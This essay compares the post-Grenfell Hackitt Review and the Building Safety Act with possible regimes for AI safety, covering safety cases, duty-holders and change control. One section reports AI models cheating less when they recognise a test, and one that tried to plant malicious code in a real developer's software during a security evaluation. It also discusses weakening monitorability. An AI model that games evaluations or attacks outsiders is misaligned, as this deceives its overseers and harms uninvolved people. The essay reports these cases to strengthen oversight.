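# The Hackitt Review after the Grenfell Tower fire as a model for AI safety regulation

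## The fire, the review and the Building Safety Act

The Independent Review of Building Regulations and Fire Safety, usually called the Hackitt Review, examined how England regulates the design, construction and management of tall residential buildings. The UK government commissioned it in 2017, after a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. Dame Judith Hackitt, a chemical engineer, led the review and published her conclusions in *Building a Safer Future* (2018). Parliament put many of her proposals into the Building Safety Act 2022, which regulates tall blocks of flats in England more strictly than other buildings. Someone must be responsible for safety at every stage and someone must keep the safety records, and a project must satisfy a regulator at fixed points before it can continue. Engineers and politicians have suggested some of the same measures for advanced AI, and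 there is now a record of what happened when a government applied them to buildings.

### The fire and the warnings before it

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey council block in North Kensington, built in the early 1970s. Its designers assumed that thick walls and fire doors would contain a fire in the flat where it began until firefighters arrived, so everyone else could "stay put". The tower had a single staircase and no central alarm. In 2015 and 2016 contractors refurbished it, covering the concrete with insulation and cladding panels to make the flats warmer and the block better looking. Each panel consisted of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic.

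On 14 June 2017 a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor kitchen. A resident rang the fire brigade at 00.54, according to The Week (2024), and the first engine arrived five minutes later. Firefighters had put out the kitchen fire by 01.21, but flames had already escaped through the window into the cladding. They reached the roof by 01.27 and had spread to every side of the tower by about 04.00. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded that the cladding's polyethylene-cored panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. He also thought it more likely than not that the insulation boards had contributed, Inside Housing reported.

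The government had years of warning about the danger of cladding fires. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published*, by the housing body ARCH, lists the warnings that the Inquiry identified. Cladding burned at Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block in Merseyside, in the early 1990s, and again at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, after which a committee of MPs repeated the concern about cladding. In 2001 the type of cladding later used at Grenfell "burned violently" in safety tests, but the results stayed confidential and ministers did not tighten the rules.

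In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in Southwark, killed six residents. The coroner, Frances Kirkham, made recommendations about the advice to stay put and about Approved Document B, the government's guidance on meeting the fire safety requirements of the building regulations. Prospect's *Lessons from Grenfell* (2021) recounts how the government ignored these recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Inquiry found the official response defensive and dismissive, and it linked the wider neglect of fire safety to the government's enthusiasm for deregulation. So by 2017 the government had sixteen-year-old test results and a coroner's specific recommendations on file, but no one who held them was under enough pressure to act on them.

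### Hackitt and the Robens principle

Hackitt's background was in the chemical industry. She had worked as a process engineer at Exxon's Fawley refinery, later ran the industry's trade association, and until 2016 chaired the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, including at chemical plants and on offshore oil platforms. That career seems to have shaped her review. She treated a tower block much as an engineer treats a chemical plant, as a system with several layers of protection in which nobody should rely too heavily on any single layer.

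The MP David Lammy attacked Hackitt for not having studied the details of the Grenfell fire, and the survivors' group Grenfell United criticised her for not recommending a ban on combustible cladding, which the government later introduced anyway. Her defence, in effect, was that a ban deals with only one material, and that the same industry under the same oversight would in time install something else dangerous. That is a reasonable argument for doing more than banning the panels, but a much weaker one for not banning them.

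Hackitt's central idea was that those who create a risk should own and manage it. Lord Robens had reached the same conclusion in the early 1970s, when he reviewed Britain's health and safety law. An inspector can check a factory, but the firm running it knows it best and must carry the responsibility. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 on this principle. In 1975, however, as Hackitt pointed out, the government excluded building safety from the HSE's remit. The law came to place clearer duties on firms to protect the workers building a tower than to protect its future residents.

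Hackitt wanted to close that gap, and she had a model from the same industry. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, first introduced in 1994, give the client, the designers and the contractors on a project explicit duties for safety on site. Deaths and injuries on building sites fell in the years that followed. She described the fall as happening alongside the regulations, which is fair, but this does not establish how much of it they caused.

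### Four causes and a "race to the bottom"

Hackitt traced the failure to four causes. The first was ignorance. People who needed to read the regulations and guidance often did not, or misunderstood them. The second was indifference. Firms mainly wanted to build quickly and cheaply, dismissed concerns from residents and colleagues, and in some cases exploited ambiguous guidance to get around its purpose. Third, responsibilities were unclear because work passed down long chains of subcontractors. Finally, oversight was weak. Regulators did not adjust their scrutiny to the size or complexity of a project, they often failed to pursue breaches, and the penalties were too small to deter them.

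Together these causes, which reinforce each other, had produced what she called a "race to the bottom". If two contractors bid for the same job and only one has priced in proper fire protection, the cheaper bid wins when the client cannot tell the difference and no regulator is likely to find out. The careful firm then has to cut its price or lose work. At Grenfell, the organisation managing the tower dropped its first contractor for being £1.6 million over budget, put the job out to tender, and chose a bid £2.5 million lower than the first firm's price. Choosing a lower bid is ordinary practice and proves nothing by itself, but in a market like this one, nothing else in the system countered the pressure to cut costs.

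This is why Hackitt insisted that her recommendations formed one package and not a "shopping list". Her reasoning is easiest to see by following one building through the scheme. A client who wants to build a tower appoints a principal designer and a principal contractor. All three are duty-holders, who are legally responsible for safety at a given stage. The project must satisfy the regulator at three gateways before it can proceed: at planning permission, when the full plans are ready, and on completion. During construction, change control rules require the contractor to record departures from the approved design and get permission for significant ones. These records go into the "golden thread", a digital file of safety information that passes to the eventual owner. The owner uses it to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the building is acceptably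 safe to live in. The owner presents this case to the regulator at regular intervals.

Each part depends on others. Without change control, the golden thread does not match the building as built, and without the golden thread, the owner has little evidence for a safety case. Hackitt wanted outcome-based rules, which state the required result and let those doing the work choose the method. She acknowledged that such rules rely heavily on competent people, since both the builder and the regulator must exercise judgement.

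Hackitt also asked the industry to change its behaviour at once, without waiting for legislation. By January 2022 she was complaining publicly that construction firms had waited.

### What Parliament enacted

The Act became law on 28 April 2022, almost four years after the review. The explanatory notes published with the bill that January (UK Parliament, 2022) show that it kept most of Hackitt's proposals, including gateways, the golden thread, safety cases and compulsory reporting of safety incidents. The Act departs from her proposals in other places.

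| Subject | Hackitt's proposal (2018) | Building Safety Act 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings covered | Residential buildings of ten storeys or more | At least 18 metres or seven storeys, with at least two homes |
| Regulator | A joint authority of local building control, fire services and the HSE | A single Building Safety Regulator, at first within the HSE |
| Responsibility for an occupied building | The owner or superior landlord | An "accountable person" |
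| Building safety manager | Compulsory | Dropped before the Act passed |
| Gateways | Three | Kept, with the detail left to secondary legislation |
| Golden thread and safety case | Both compulsory | Both kept |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for key duty-holders | Kept |

Parliament covered more buildings than Hackitt had proposed. She chose a threshold of ten storeys because fires were likelier in purpose-built flats of that height, and she estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 buildings would qualify. Section 65 of the Building Safety Act 2022 sets the lower threshold in the table, and ministers can amend it by regulation. Height is a crude measure because it ignores who lives in a building. A low-rise care home full of people who cannot walk may be harder to evacuate than a tower. The Inquiry called for a review of the definition for this reason. In December 2025 the regulator found too little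 evidence to change it, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, which cited figures including a rate of 10.8 deaths per 1,000 fires in flats of ten storeys or more. That rate covers the buildings Hackitt had picked, so it is better evidence for using height than for setting the threshold at 18 metres.

The government departed more clearly from Hackitt's advice in its choice of regulator. Hackitt wrote that there was "no need for a new regulator", and she worried that creating one would draw expertise away from three bodies that still had other work. The government preferred a single body. Legally, this body was not new at first, because the Act made the HSE the regulator. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate body only in January 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the Inquiry judged the reforms to have left regulation fragmented.

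The building safety manager was the most visible loss. Hackitt had wanted every owner either to take on the role or to nominate a named person with the right skills to manage safety from day to day and deal with residents. The House of Lords agreed to remove the duty in March 2022, according to UK Parliament's *Building Safety Bill completes passage through Parliament*. The government's stated aim was to give accountable persons flexibility, according to Specification Online's *Government seeks to ditch key role in amended Building Safety Bill* (2022). Cost was also a factor. CIBSE Journal, a magazine for building services engineers, described growing concern that residents would end up paying for the managers. Legal accountability stayed with the owner, as it had in Hackitt's scheme, but there was no longer a guarantee that someone competent would do the work. Hackitt thought outcome-based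 rules depended on competence more than anything else.

### Why the case bears on AI

Writers on AI governance tend to take their precedents from fields other than construction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, describes researchers drawing lessons from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, compared ignored warnings about AI with the 2008 financial crash and the Boeing 737 Max in *We are ignoring all the warnings about AI*, for The House. These comparisons are good for some purposes, but a small number of large organisations build nuclear plants and airliners, under regulators who have watched them for decades. Construction is far more scattered, and so is much of the AI industry. A handful of frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and a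 very large number of other firms adapt those models, build products on them and use them. Nuclear power may be the better guide to the developers, but the building trade looks closer to everything downstream of them.

Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, described AI systems as the work of a network of actors, each responsible for a different part of training and development. Hackitt found that responsibility became unclear in this kind of arrangement. Changes can also do unexpected damage. At Grenfell, a project meant partly to save heat altered how the whole building would burn. Similarly, a firm that trains a model further for a narrow purpose can weaken the original developer's safeguards without intending to or noticing.

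Guidance has trouble keeping up with new methods in both construction and AI. Hackitt found the Approved Documents very slow to adapt to new building techniques, and AI changes much faster than construction. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2023 response to a government consultation on behalf of 43 British engineering organisations, the National Engineering Policy Centre warned that regulators were struggling to understand the technology well enough to judge compliance, and had to compete with industry for the few people who did. Rules about outcomes appeal largely because they need less rewriting when methods change. In June 2026 Lord Holmes called in the House of Lords for a "principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill (Hansard, 2026).

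AI companies face commercial pressure too. Builders competed mostly on price, whereas AI companies compete heavily on capability and on being first, and they have secrets to protect. The National Engineering Policy Centre reported support for publishing safety cases for AI, but cautioned that competition would limit how much detail companies were willing to include.

The comparison is weakest on the hazard itself. Engineers knew how polyethylene burns, and a test in 2001 had shown how the panels would behave in a fire, but people failed to act on that knowledge. Some of the equivalent knowledge about AI does not yet exist. The National Engineering Policy Centre noted that an AI system can respond differently to the same input, so developers cannot always supply evidence of how it will behave in every case. A regime like Hackitt's can force a company to produce the evidence it has and name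 who is accountable for it, but it cannot provide evidence that would require tests not yet invented.

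## Outcome-based rules and safety cases

England's building regulations were already outcome-based when Grenfell Tower burned. Since 1985 they had consisted mostly of short statements of what a building must achieve. Under requirement B4(1), external walls "shall adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls" and from one building to another, given the building's height, use and position. The requirement doesn't mention any material or test. The outcome it set was sensible, but contractors still fixed polyethylene to the 24-storey tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) found compelling evidence that the refurbished walls broke the requirement and that they had actively promoted the fire instead of resisting it.

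### How guidance became a rulebook

Designers could not easily tell what "adequately" required. Those who wanted a firmer answer turned to Approved Document B, which said that above 18 metres the outer surface of a wall should meet a rating called Class 0 and the insulation should be of "limited combustibility". Following the guidance did not guarantee compliance with the regulations. But under the Building Act 1984, a builder who had followed an Approved Document could use that in court as evidence of having complied, so most people in the trade had little reason to look beyond the guidance.

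The Class 0 rating was based on how a small sample behaved when flame met its surface. An aluminium-faced panel could pass because the metal shielded the plastic core during the test. The Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, judged the rating unsuitable for panels of this kind and the guidance on external walls badly flawed. A designer could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and still design a wall that broke the law.

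Hackitt had identified part of this problem in 2018, when she wrote that the Approved Documents together turned an outcome-based system into one "often inferred by users to be prescriptive". There were about 20 documents, arranged roughly by trade, so a team could satisfy the one on energy efficiency by using thicker insulation without considering how it affected the fire strategy.

The Inquiry wanted every section of Approved Document B to warn readers that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the law. It also questioned the assumption behind "stay put" advice, now that so many older blocks have new cladding. Ministers have amended parts of the document since the 2017 fire, but the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for recommendations on a wider update.

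The law had replaced prescription with outcomes long before Hackitt's review, and her report says the framework "will remain outcome-based". She wanted to add competent people, proof that they had achieved the outcome, and a regulator able to test the proof. She also wanted industry to take over writing the technical guidance, overseen by a body chosen by government. That proposal looks worse after the Inquiry's findings about manufacturers, described below. The Inquiry instead asked for academics and people new to such bodies to help advise on the guidance.

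### What goes into a safety case

The duty-holder presents the proof in a safety case. British regulators first formally required one in the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries mostly adopted the method after a disaster. For a block of flats, the duty-holder begins by listing the hazards, meaning the ways a serious fire or structural failure could start and spread. Hackitt wanted this list to cover interactions and faults as well as single causes. For example, the size and position of the windows affect how fire climbs cladding, and a power cut or loss of water pressure could disable equipment during a fire.

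The duty-holder then sets out the layers of protection against each hazard. Sprinklers, non-combustible materials and fire-resisting walls between flats help prevent a major fire. If one happens, sprinklers also limit the harm, as do escape routes, facilities for firefighters and a list of residents who need help getting out.

The duty-holder then gives evidence that the layers exist and work: maintenance and test records, the latest fire risk assessment, proof that someone acted on it, and reasons to believe the assessor was competent. Hackitt had heard that many fire risk assessments were "tick box" exercises that ignored whether residents had damaged or removed the fire protection inside their flats. The duty-holder also describes the management system, which covers who inspects what, how residents can take part and what happens in an emergency. The regulator reviews the whole case about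 every five years, or sooner after an incident or before a major refurbishment, and can order improvements.

A safety case is more than a folder of certificates because it includes an argument connecting the evidence to a claim. Suppose an owner claims that a fire in one flat will not trap the people above it. The argument might be that the flats' front doors hold back fire for 30 minutes and that vents keep smoke out of the staircase. A laboratory certificate for the doors supports this argument only if the doors in the building match the one tested and nobody has since planed them down or removed the closers. Writing out the argument shows the owner that someone needs to check the doors.

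### How safe is safe enough

Hackitt's test was that the duty-holder should reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from workplace safety law and favours safety, because the duty-holder may refuse a measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Building Safety Act instead requires the accountable person to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a fire or structural failure and to reduce its severity. A court might well reach the same result under either phrase, but the Act does not explicitly favour safety in this way, and the decades of judgments that explain Hackitt's phrase do not automatically apply to it.

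Suppose a tower has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 20 people, and a new measure would halve that chance for 30 years.

- Expected deaths without the measure: 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.002 a year
- Expected deaths avoided: 0.002 × ½ × 30 = 0.03
- Value at £2 million per life: 0.03 × £2 million = £60,000

If the measure costs £50,000, the owner should install it. At £100,000 the cost exceeds the benefit but is not grossly disproportionate to it, so Hackitt's test would probably still require the measure, though the owner would have more room to argue under the Act. At £5 million the owner could refuse under either.

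This calculation depends on knowing the probability. If the yearly chance lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the same measure is worth anything from £6,000 to £6 million, and the £5 million cost that looked absurd is justified at the top of the range. Weighting the sum in favour of safety does not help, because it raises both ends by the same proportion. Averaging does not help much either. If every tenfold step in the range is equally likely, the average value is roughly £870,000, but about 90% of that comes from the highest step, so the decision depends largely on whether the worst estimates are believable.

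Rare failures are easier to measure in buildings than in AI because there are many buildings and they stand for a long time. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, one can be 95% confident that its yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a type of fire happens less than once per 10,000 building-years therefore takes about 30,000 building-years without one, which 3,000 towers provide in a decade. No such record exists for severe harm from AI. Estimates of its probability could easily differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of possible deaths is just as uncertain, and developers replace their models within months. Developers can partly compensate by running thousands of tests in a week, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

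### The ban on combustible cladding

A flat ban looks more attractive when a calculation is this fragile, and the government chose one for cladding. On the day Hackitt published her report without recommending a ban, ministers said they would consult on one. Survivors had demanded a ban, and the Royal Institute of British Architects also objected to her approach because it wanted some fixed minimum requirements, including non-combustible cladding and sprinklers. The ban took effect in December 2018. It allows only materials in the top two European fire classes in the external walls of hospitals, care homes, student housing and new residential buildings above 18 metres, except for small components such as seals. In 2022 ministers extended the ban to hotels and prohibited metal panels with polyethylene cores on buildings of any height.

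Evidence supported Hackitt's argument that a ban deals with only one kind of material. While she was writing the final report, a door sold as resisting fire for 30 minutes failed sooner in a test, and a fire spread up a tower block through its wooden balconies. On the Ledbury Estate in London, nobody could produce records showing whether essential safety work had been carried out. A ban on combustible walls and balconies does not address the door or the missing records, and it may encourage an owner to think that the building is now safe. The ban in the 2018 rules also covered structural timber in outer walls, which some architects wanted to use because it has a smaller carbon footprint than concrete or steel.

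The case for the ban is that people need little expertise to apply it. A building inspector can check a product's fire class without modelling how the whole façade would burn, and a contractor cannot argue that a forbidden panel is adequate in the circumstances. Outcome-based rules depend on competent people throughout the trade, and Hackitt found that competence was patchy. Training those people takes years, whereas ministers brought the ban into force eighteen months after the fire.

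Another argument for it is in her report, where she wrote that some physical layers, including non-combustible materials, inherently protect better than layers that depend on someone installing and maintaining them properly. If so, it makes sense to require those layers by law and use case-by-case argument for the rest of the building, which is roughly what England now does.

### Manipulated product tests

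Both approaches depend on honest tests, and the Inquiry found that manufacturers had corrupted them. Celotex made most of the insulation used on Grenfell Tower. To sell the product for tall buildings in 2014, it needed to pass a large-scale fire test on a mock-up wall. The Inquiry found that Celotex placed fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the mock-up to ensure that it passed, and that the published test report left them out. The report therefore misled buyers into thinking that the wall it described had been tested.

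Arconic made the cladding panels, which fitters could either rivet flat to the building or fold into trays called cassettes. Tests from 2004 onwards showed that cassettes, which the contractors used at Grenfell, burned far more dangerously than riveted panels. According to the Inquiry, Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of that danger from the market while it went on selling the panels. The company has denied selling an unsafe product.

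A safety case built on either set of results could have been competent and well argued but still wrong, and checking its logic would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have needed to see every test, including the failures, and to compare the tested sample with the product on sale. The Inquiry therefore recommended that manufacturers give the regulator the full testing history of any product it certifies.

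### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers also test their own products, and since 2024 several groups have proposed that they present the results as safety cases. Most of the published examples are sketches, and they rely on a few kinds of argument. One is that the model cannot do the harmful thing (inability). For cyberattacks, a developer might identify the steps an attacker would need help with, turn them into test tasks and show that the model fails them. Another is that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried (control). Inability arguments stop holding as models improve, so safety cases are likely to rely increasingly on control.

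Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticised this work from the standpoint of older safety-critical industries, mainly over timing. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release, and their evidence is largely that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that nobody certifies an aircraft engine just because it has not failed yet. Testing an engine by firing birds into it is one step in a longer argument about its design.

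They also found errors in the arguments themselves. One sketch cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim, which is the same gap as in the fire-door example. They warn of "paper safety", where a company writes the case to confirm a decision it has already made. This has happened in other fields. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence.

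The criticism about timing is persuasive, and it matches Hackitt's view that a building's safety case should begin with its design. But the comparison with engines is limited, because an engineer can calculate the effect of thickening a fan blade, while a developer who changes the training data usually has to train and test the model to learn the effect. A record of those decisions would show whether the company had acted carefully and might explain a bad result, but the company would still depend on testing.

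The law requires little of this so far. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins and colleagues note, but no UK statute requires one. The closest official equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Signatories must explain why the severe risks from each of their most capable models are acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Signing is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, much as following Approved Document B is one way to show compliance with the building regulations. Companies may come to treat the code as their whole duty, as happened with Approved Document B. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, but does not require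 them to argue that their models are safe enough.

### When a model recognises a test

Insulation burns the same way whether or not it is being tested, so Celotex had to tamper with its test to get a misleading result. A language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, so its results can mislead even if everyone running the test is honest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a particularly clear example.

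A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for such a connection with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema pointed out, the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

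One small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. With one added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, though, an evaluator who relied on recognisable tests would understate the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

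An incident has already produced a disagreement of this kind. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined. They disagreed about whether newer models had done better because of improved training or because those models recognised the test.

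Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

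Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for a model's safety than they used to be, though bad results still count heavily against it. This matters because a case for releasing a model needs good results. Control arguments have the same problem, since they depend on monitors catching what the tests missed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

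### Where a fixed prohibition would work better

The cladding ban worked as a rule because the hazard was well understood, safer materials were on sale and an inspector could recognise a breach. Some practices in AI come close to meeting those conditions. A regulator could ban developers from testing offensive hacking on systems that can reach the open internet, which would close the route by which the July incident reached an outsider. It could also ban companies from leaving failed safety tests out of the evidence they submit, and from training a model in ways that reward it for hiding its reasoning from monitors. An inspector could check the first rule from network settings and the other two from company records, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

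Most of what people want from an AI system is harder to write down as a specific rule. Whether a model's help to a chemist is dangerous depends on the question, the chemist and what is already in the textbooks. A list of forbidden topics would block much legitimate work and miss dangerous requests phrased in new ways. A stated outcome and a safety case work better here, even though the evidence may be weak. Numerical limits need particular care. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A model could stay below the threshold and still be unsafe, just as the Grenfell panels met Class 0 and were unsafe.

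## Named duty-holders and the golden thread of information

Rules and safety cases are of little use if nobody has to answer for them. At the public inquiry, nearly all the firms that worked on Grenfell Tower's new walls said that making the walls comply with the law had been someone else's job. Morby's *Grenfell Tower firms accused of merry-go-round of buck passing* reports that when the second phase of hearings opened in 2020, the Inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, said the "sole exception" was the council's building control department, which admitted its failure. ITV's *Grenfell Tower final report* (2024) quotes Millett describing the hearings as a "merry-go-round of buck-passing".

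### How the Grenfell firms passed responsibility along

The client was the Tenant Management Organisation, which ran the council's housing. It hired Rydon under a "design and build" contract, which makes one main contractor responsible for both design and construction. Studio E were the architects, and Harley Facades was the cladding subcontractor.

Studio E's Bruce Sounes told the Inquiry he didn't think an architect had to check that the drawings complied with the building regulations. He had understood this to be mainly building control's job, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*. By the following week he said it was Rydon's job, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week four*. His colleague Neil Crawford had not questioned Harley drawings that left out cavity barriers, which stop fire travelling through the gap behind the cladding. The people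 who drafted the fire safety strategy never visited the tower or finished the document, according to the law firm Howes Percival.

Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* reported the Inquiry's chairman as saying that all of these organisations had contributed to the disaster but were not equally responsible. They shifted blame partly out of self-interest, since firms facing lawsuits and a police investigation rarely accept blame. But the law had also made this easy. Hackitt pointed out that the building regulations placed the duty on "the person carrying out the work", which on a large project could mean almost anyone.

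### What each duty-holder must do

Hackitt took her three main roles (client, principal designer and principal contractor) from the 2015 version of the construction-site safety rules. Firms already knew these roles, and the people in them could influence the risk.

The client chooses competent people, gives them enough time and money, and sets up the record-keeping system. The principal designer works out how the design will meet the safety requirements and compiles the plans that the regulator will examine. The principal contractor coordinates the subcontractors, controls changes on site and leads the demonstration that the finished building complies. All three sign at completion. They can delegate tasks but not accountability. Since October 2023, the three roles have had legal duties on almost all building work in England, not just on towers.

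Three signatures help only if each firm signs for something different. Otherwise, each firm could just rely on the other two. Under Hackitt's scheme, the client had to confirm compliance only "to the best of their knowledge". A company that signs can also disappear. Harley's work at Grenfell involved two companies, one the successor to the other. The Inquiry later asked for commitments from individuals. According to Howes Percival, it wanted a senior manager at the architect's firm to state that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe, and a director or senior manager of the main contractor to give a similar undertaking about the finished building.

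Once people move in, responsibility passes to the accountable person. Fire safety law already required a "responsible person" for the shared parts of a block, but Hackitt found that these people often didn't know they had the job. Some blocks belonged to several offshore companies. She wanted the owner to give residents and the regulator a name and a UK contact address. Under the Building Safety Act, the accountable person is whoever owns the common parts or has a legal duty to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior becomes the principal accountable person, who registers the building and prepares its safety case report.

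### The golden thread

The accountable person usually did not help construct the building and depends on the information the builders hand over. Someone who drills through a wall to install broadband needs to know whether that wall is supposed to hold back fire. Hackitt's review proposed four "information products" to preserve this kind of knowledge. The last column of the table lists a possible equivalent of each for an AI system.

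| Product | What it holds | Who prepares it | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital record | The building as planned and as built, including the products used | The client starts it; the principal designer and principal contractor complete it and hand it over | A log of model versions, training data and settings |
| Fire and Emergency File | The fire strategy and the reason for each precaution | The same three, in the same order | Known hazards, safeguards and shutdown instructions |
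| Full Plans | A detailed specification showing that the design will be safe | The principal designer | The intended uses, the design and the assumptions behind them |
| Construction Control Plan | How the builders will comply and manage changes | The principal contractor | How the company will manage changes to the model |

*The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* turned these proposals into documents that applicants must submit before work starts, and added separate plans for change control and for reporting safety problems. At completion, the Building Safety Regulator's *Gateway Three* guidance calls for drawings of the building as built, evidence about every design change, and a declaration that those responsible for the building have received the golden thread. According to the roofing trade body NFRC, applicants must resubmit everything at this stage,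 even documents the regulator already has.

Older buildings are harder to document because many of the records never existed. Hackitt accepted that owners might need to open up walls to find out what was inside. If they still couldn't find out, they should record the gap and explain how they were dealing with a risk they couldn't fully describe. That seems a good rule for AI companies too, since a record that lists its gaps is more useful than one that only looks complete.

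### Change control

Hackitt repeatedly heard that builders made undocumented changes to approved designs, often through "value engineering", which means substituting cheaper materials or methods. She proposed two categories. A "major" change would go back to the regulator before work on it began, and a "minor" one would only need recording. The law now has three, which the government's guidance, *Making changes to a higher-risk building project* (2025), explains:

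- **Recordable:** the builder enters the change in a log. Swapping a product for another within the same approved specification falls here.
- **Notifiable:** the builder tells the regulator first but can then go ahead without waiting. Examples include changing the layout inside a flat or making a new opening for a pipe.
- **Major:** the builder stops any related work and waits for approval, which should take up to six weeks. Changes to the external walls, the structure or the escape routes all count.

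The applicant must also send the regulator all the advice it sought, including advice against the change.

At Grenfell, Sounes first chose zinc cladding, then added aluminium composite panels as an option after Harley suggested them. Today, swapping one for the other after approval would be a major change because it alters the external wall, so the regulator would have to review it. However, the misleading fire certificates described earlier might have fooled the regulator too.

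Under *Change control*, regulation 26 of the 2023 regulations, a change to any assumption in the approved design statement is major. This is the vaguest item on the legal list but also the most useful, because it covers changes that no one thought to list. The regulator can also decide that a type of change is notifiable or major for a particular project.

### Reporting problems without blame

Hackitt looked to aviation for ways to handle problems that surface later. Structural engineers already had a confidential reporting scheme called CROSS, but it was voluntary, and she found little evidence that anyone analysed the reports systematically. The Civil Aviation Authority requires senior people to report accidents and near misses and can punish them if they don't, but it doesn't blame them for reporting.

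Hackitt recommended the same rule for tall buildings, with public statistics on the results. English law now requires a reporting system during construction and after people move in. It covers structural and fire risks that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people. The voluntary scheme, CROSS, will continue alongside it until at least 2028, according to SpecFinish's *Navigating Gateway Three*.

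Hackitt also wanted reports to expose deliberate corner-cutting so that it could be punished, which may discourage contractors who have cut corners from reporting. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who make honest mistakes, but not those who commit gross negligence or wilful violations. Workers may also know about problems that their managers would prefer to keep quiet, so Hackitt wanted the regulator to be on the official list of bodies to which workers can report wrongdoing while keeping their legal protection against dismissal.

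### How well builders keep records

The first results from the completion stage came out in 2026, and almost all concern refurbishments. By 28 June the Building Safety Regulator (2026) had decided 124 refurbishment applications and approved 86%. Some other projects had come to the regulator after their original inspection firm stopped trading, and much of the evidence the regulator now expects did not exist for them.

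The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) reports that the regulator made 42 completion decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November. It approved 31 applications and sent back the other 11 as invalid, for reasons such as missing safety documents. About a quarter failed before anyone assessed the building, and every application that passed the initial check was approved. This suggests that firms still struggle to assemble a complete file. It is much weaker evidence about whether the files are accurate, because a complete file can still contain errors, such as a description of the wrong fire door.

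The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reported that developers who had kept accurate golden thread records got faster decisions. Those developers may also have been better builders, so the records may not explain all of the difference. New towers will be a harder test because they have far more to document. The regulator expects the first application for a new tower in April 2027, according to Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*.

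### Who would hold the duties for AI

A building project starts with a client who hires everyone else, whereas in AI the client usually arrives last. A developer trains a general-purpose model before it knows who most of its customers will be. Another firm may then adapt the model for legal work or customer service, and a third may put it into use. The third firm most resembles a client because it decides what the system is for, but it had no say in how the developer built the model and may know little about the process.

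The duties therefore have to follow what each firm can control. The developer should answer for the model's general behaviour, tell customers about its known limits and warn them when it finds a defect or changes the model. A firm that adapts the model should answer for the effects of the adaptation and repeat the relevant safety tests. The firm that deploys it seems closest to an accountable person, because it controls what the system can access and is likely to see the first signs of trouble. Users resemble residents, whom Hackitt expected to look after fire safety inside their own flats but not to understand the whole building. A company that does several of these jobs should hold the duties of each.

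Current law concentrates on the developer:

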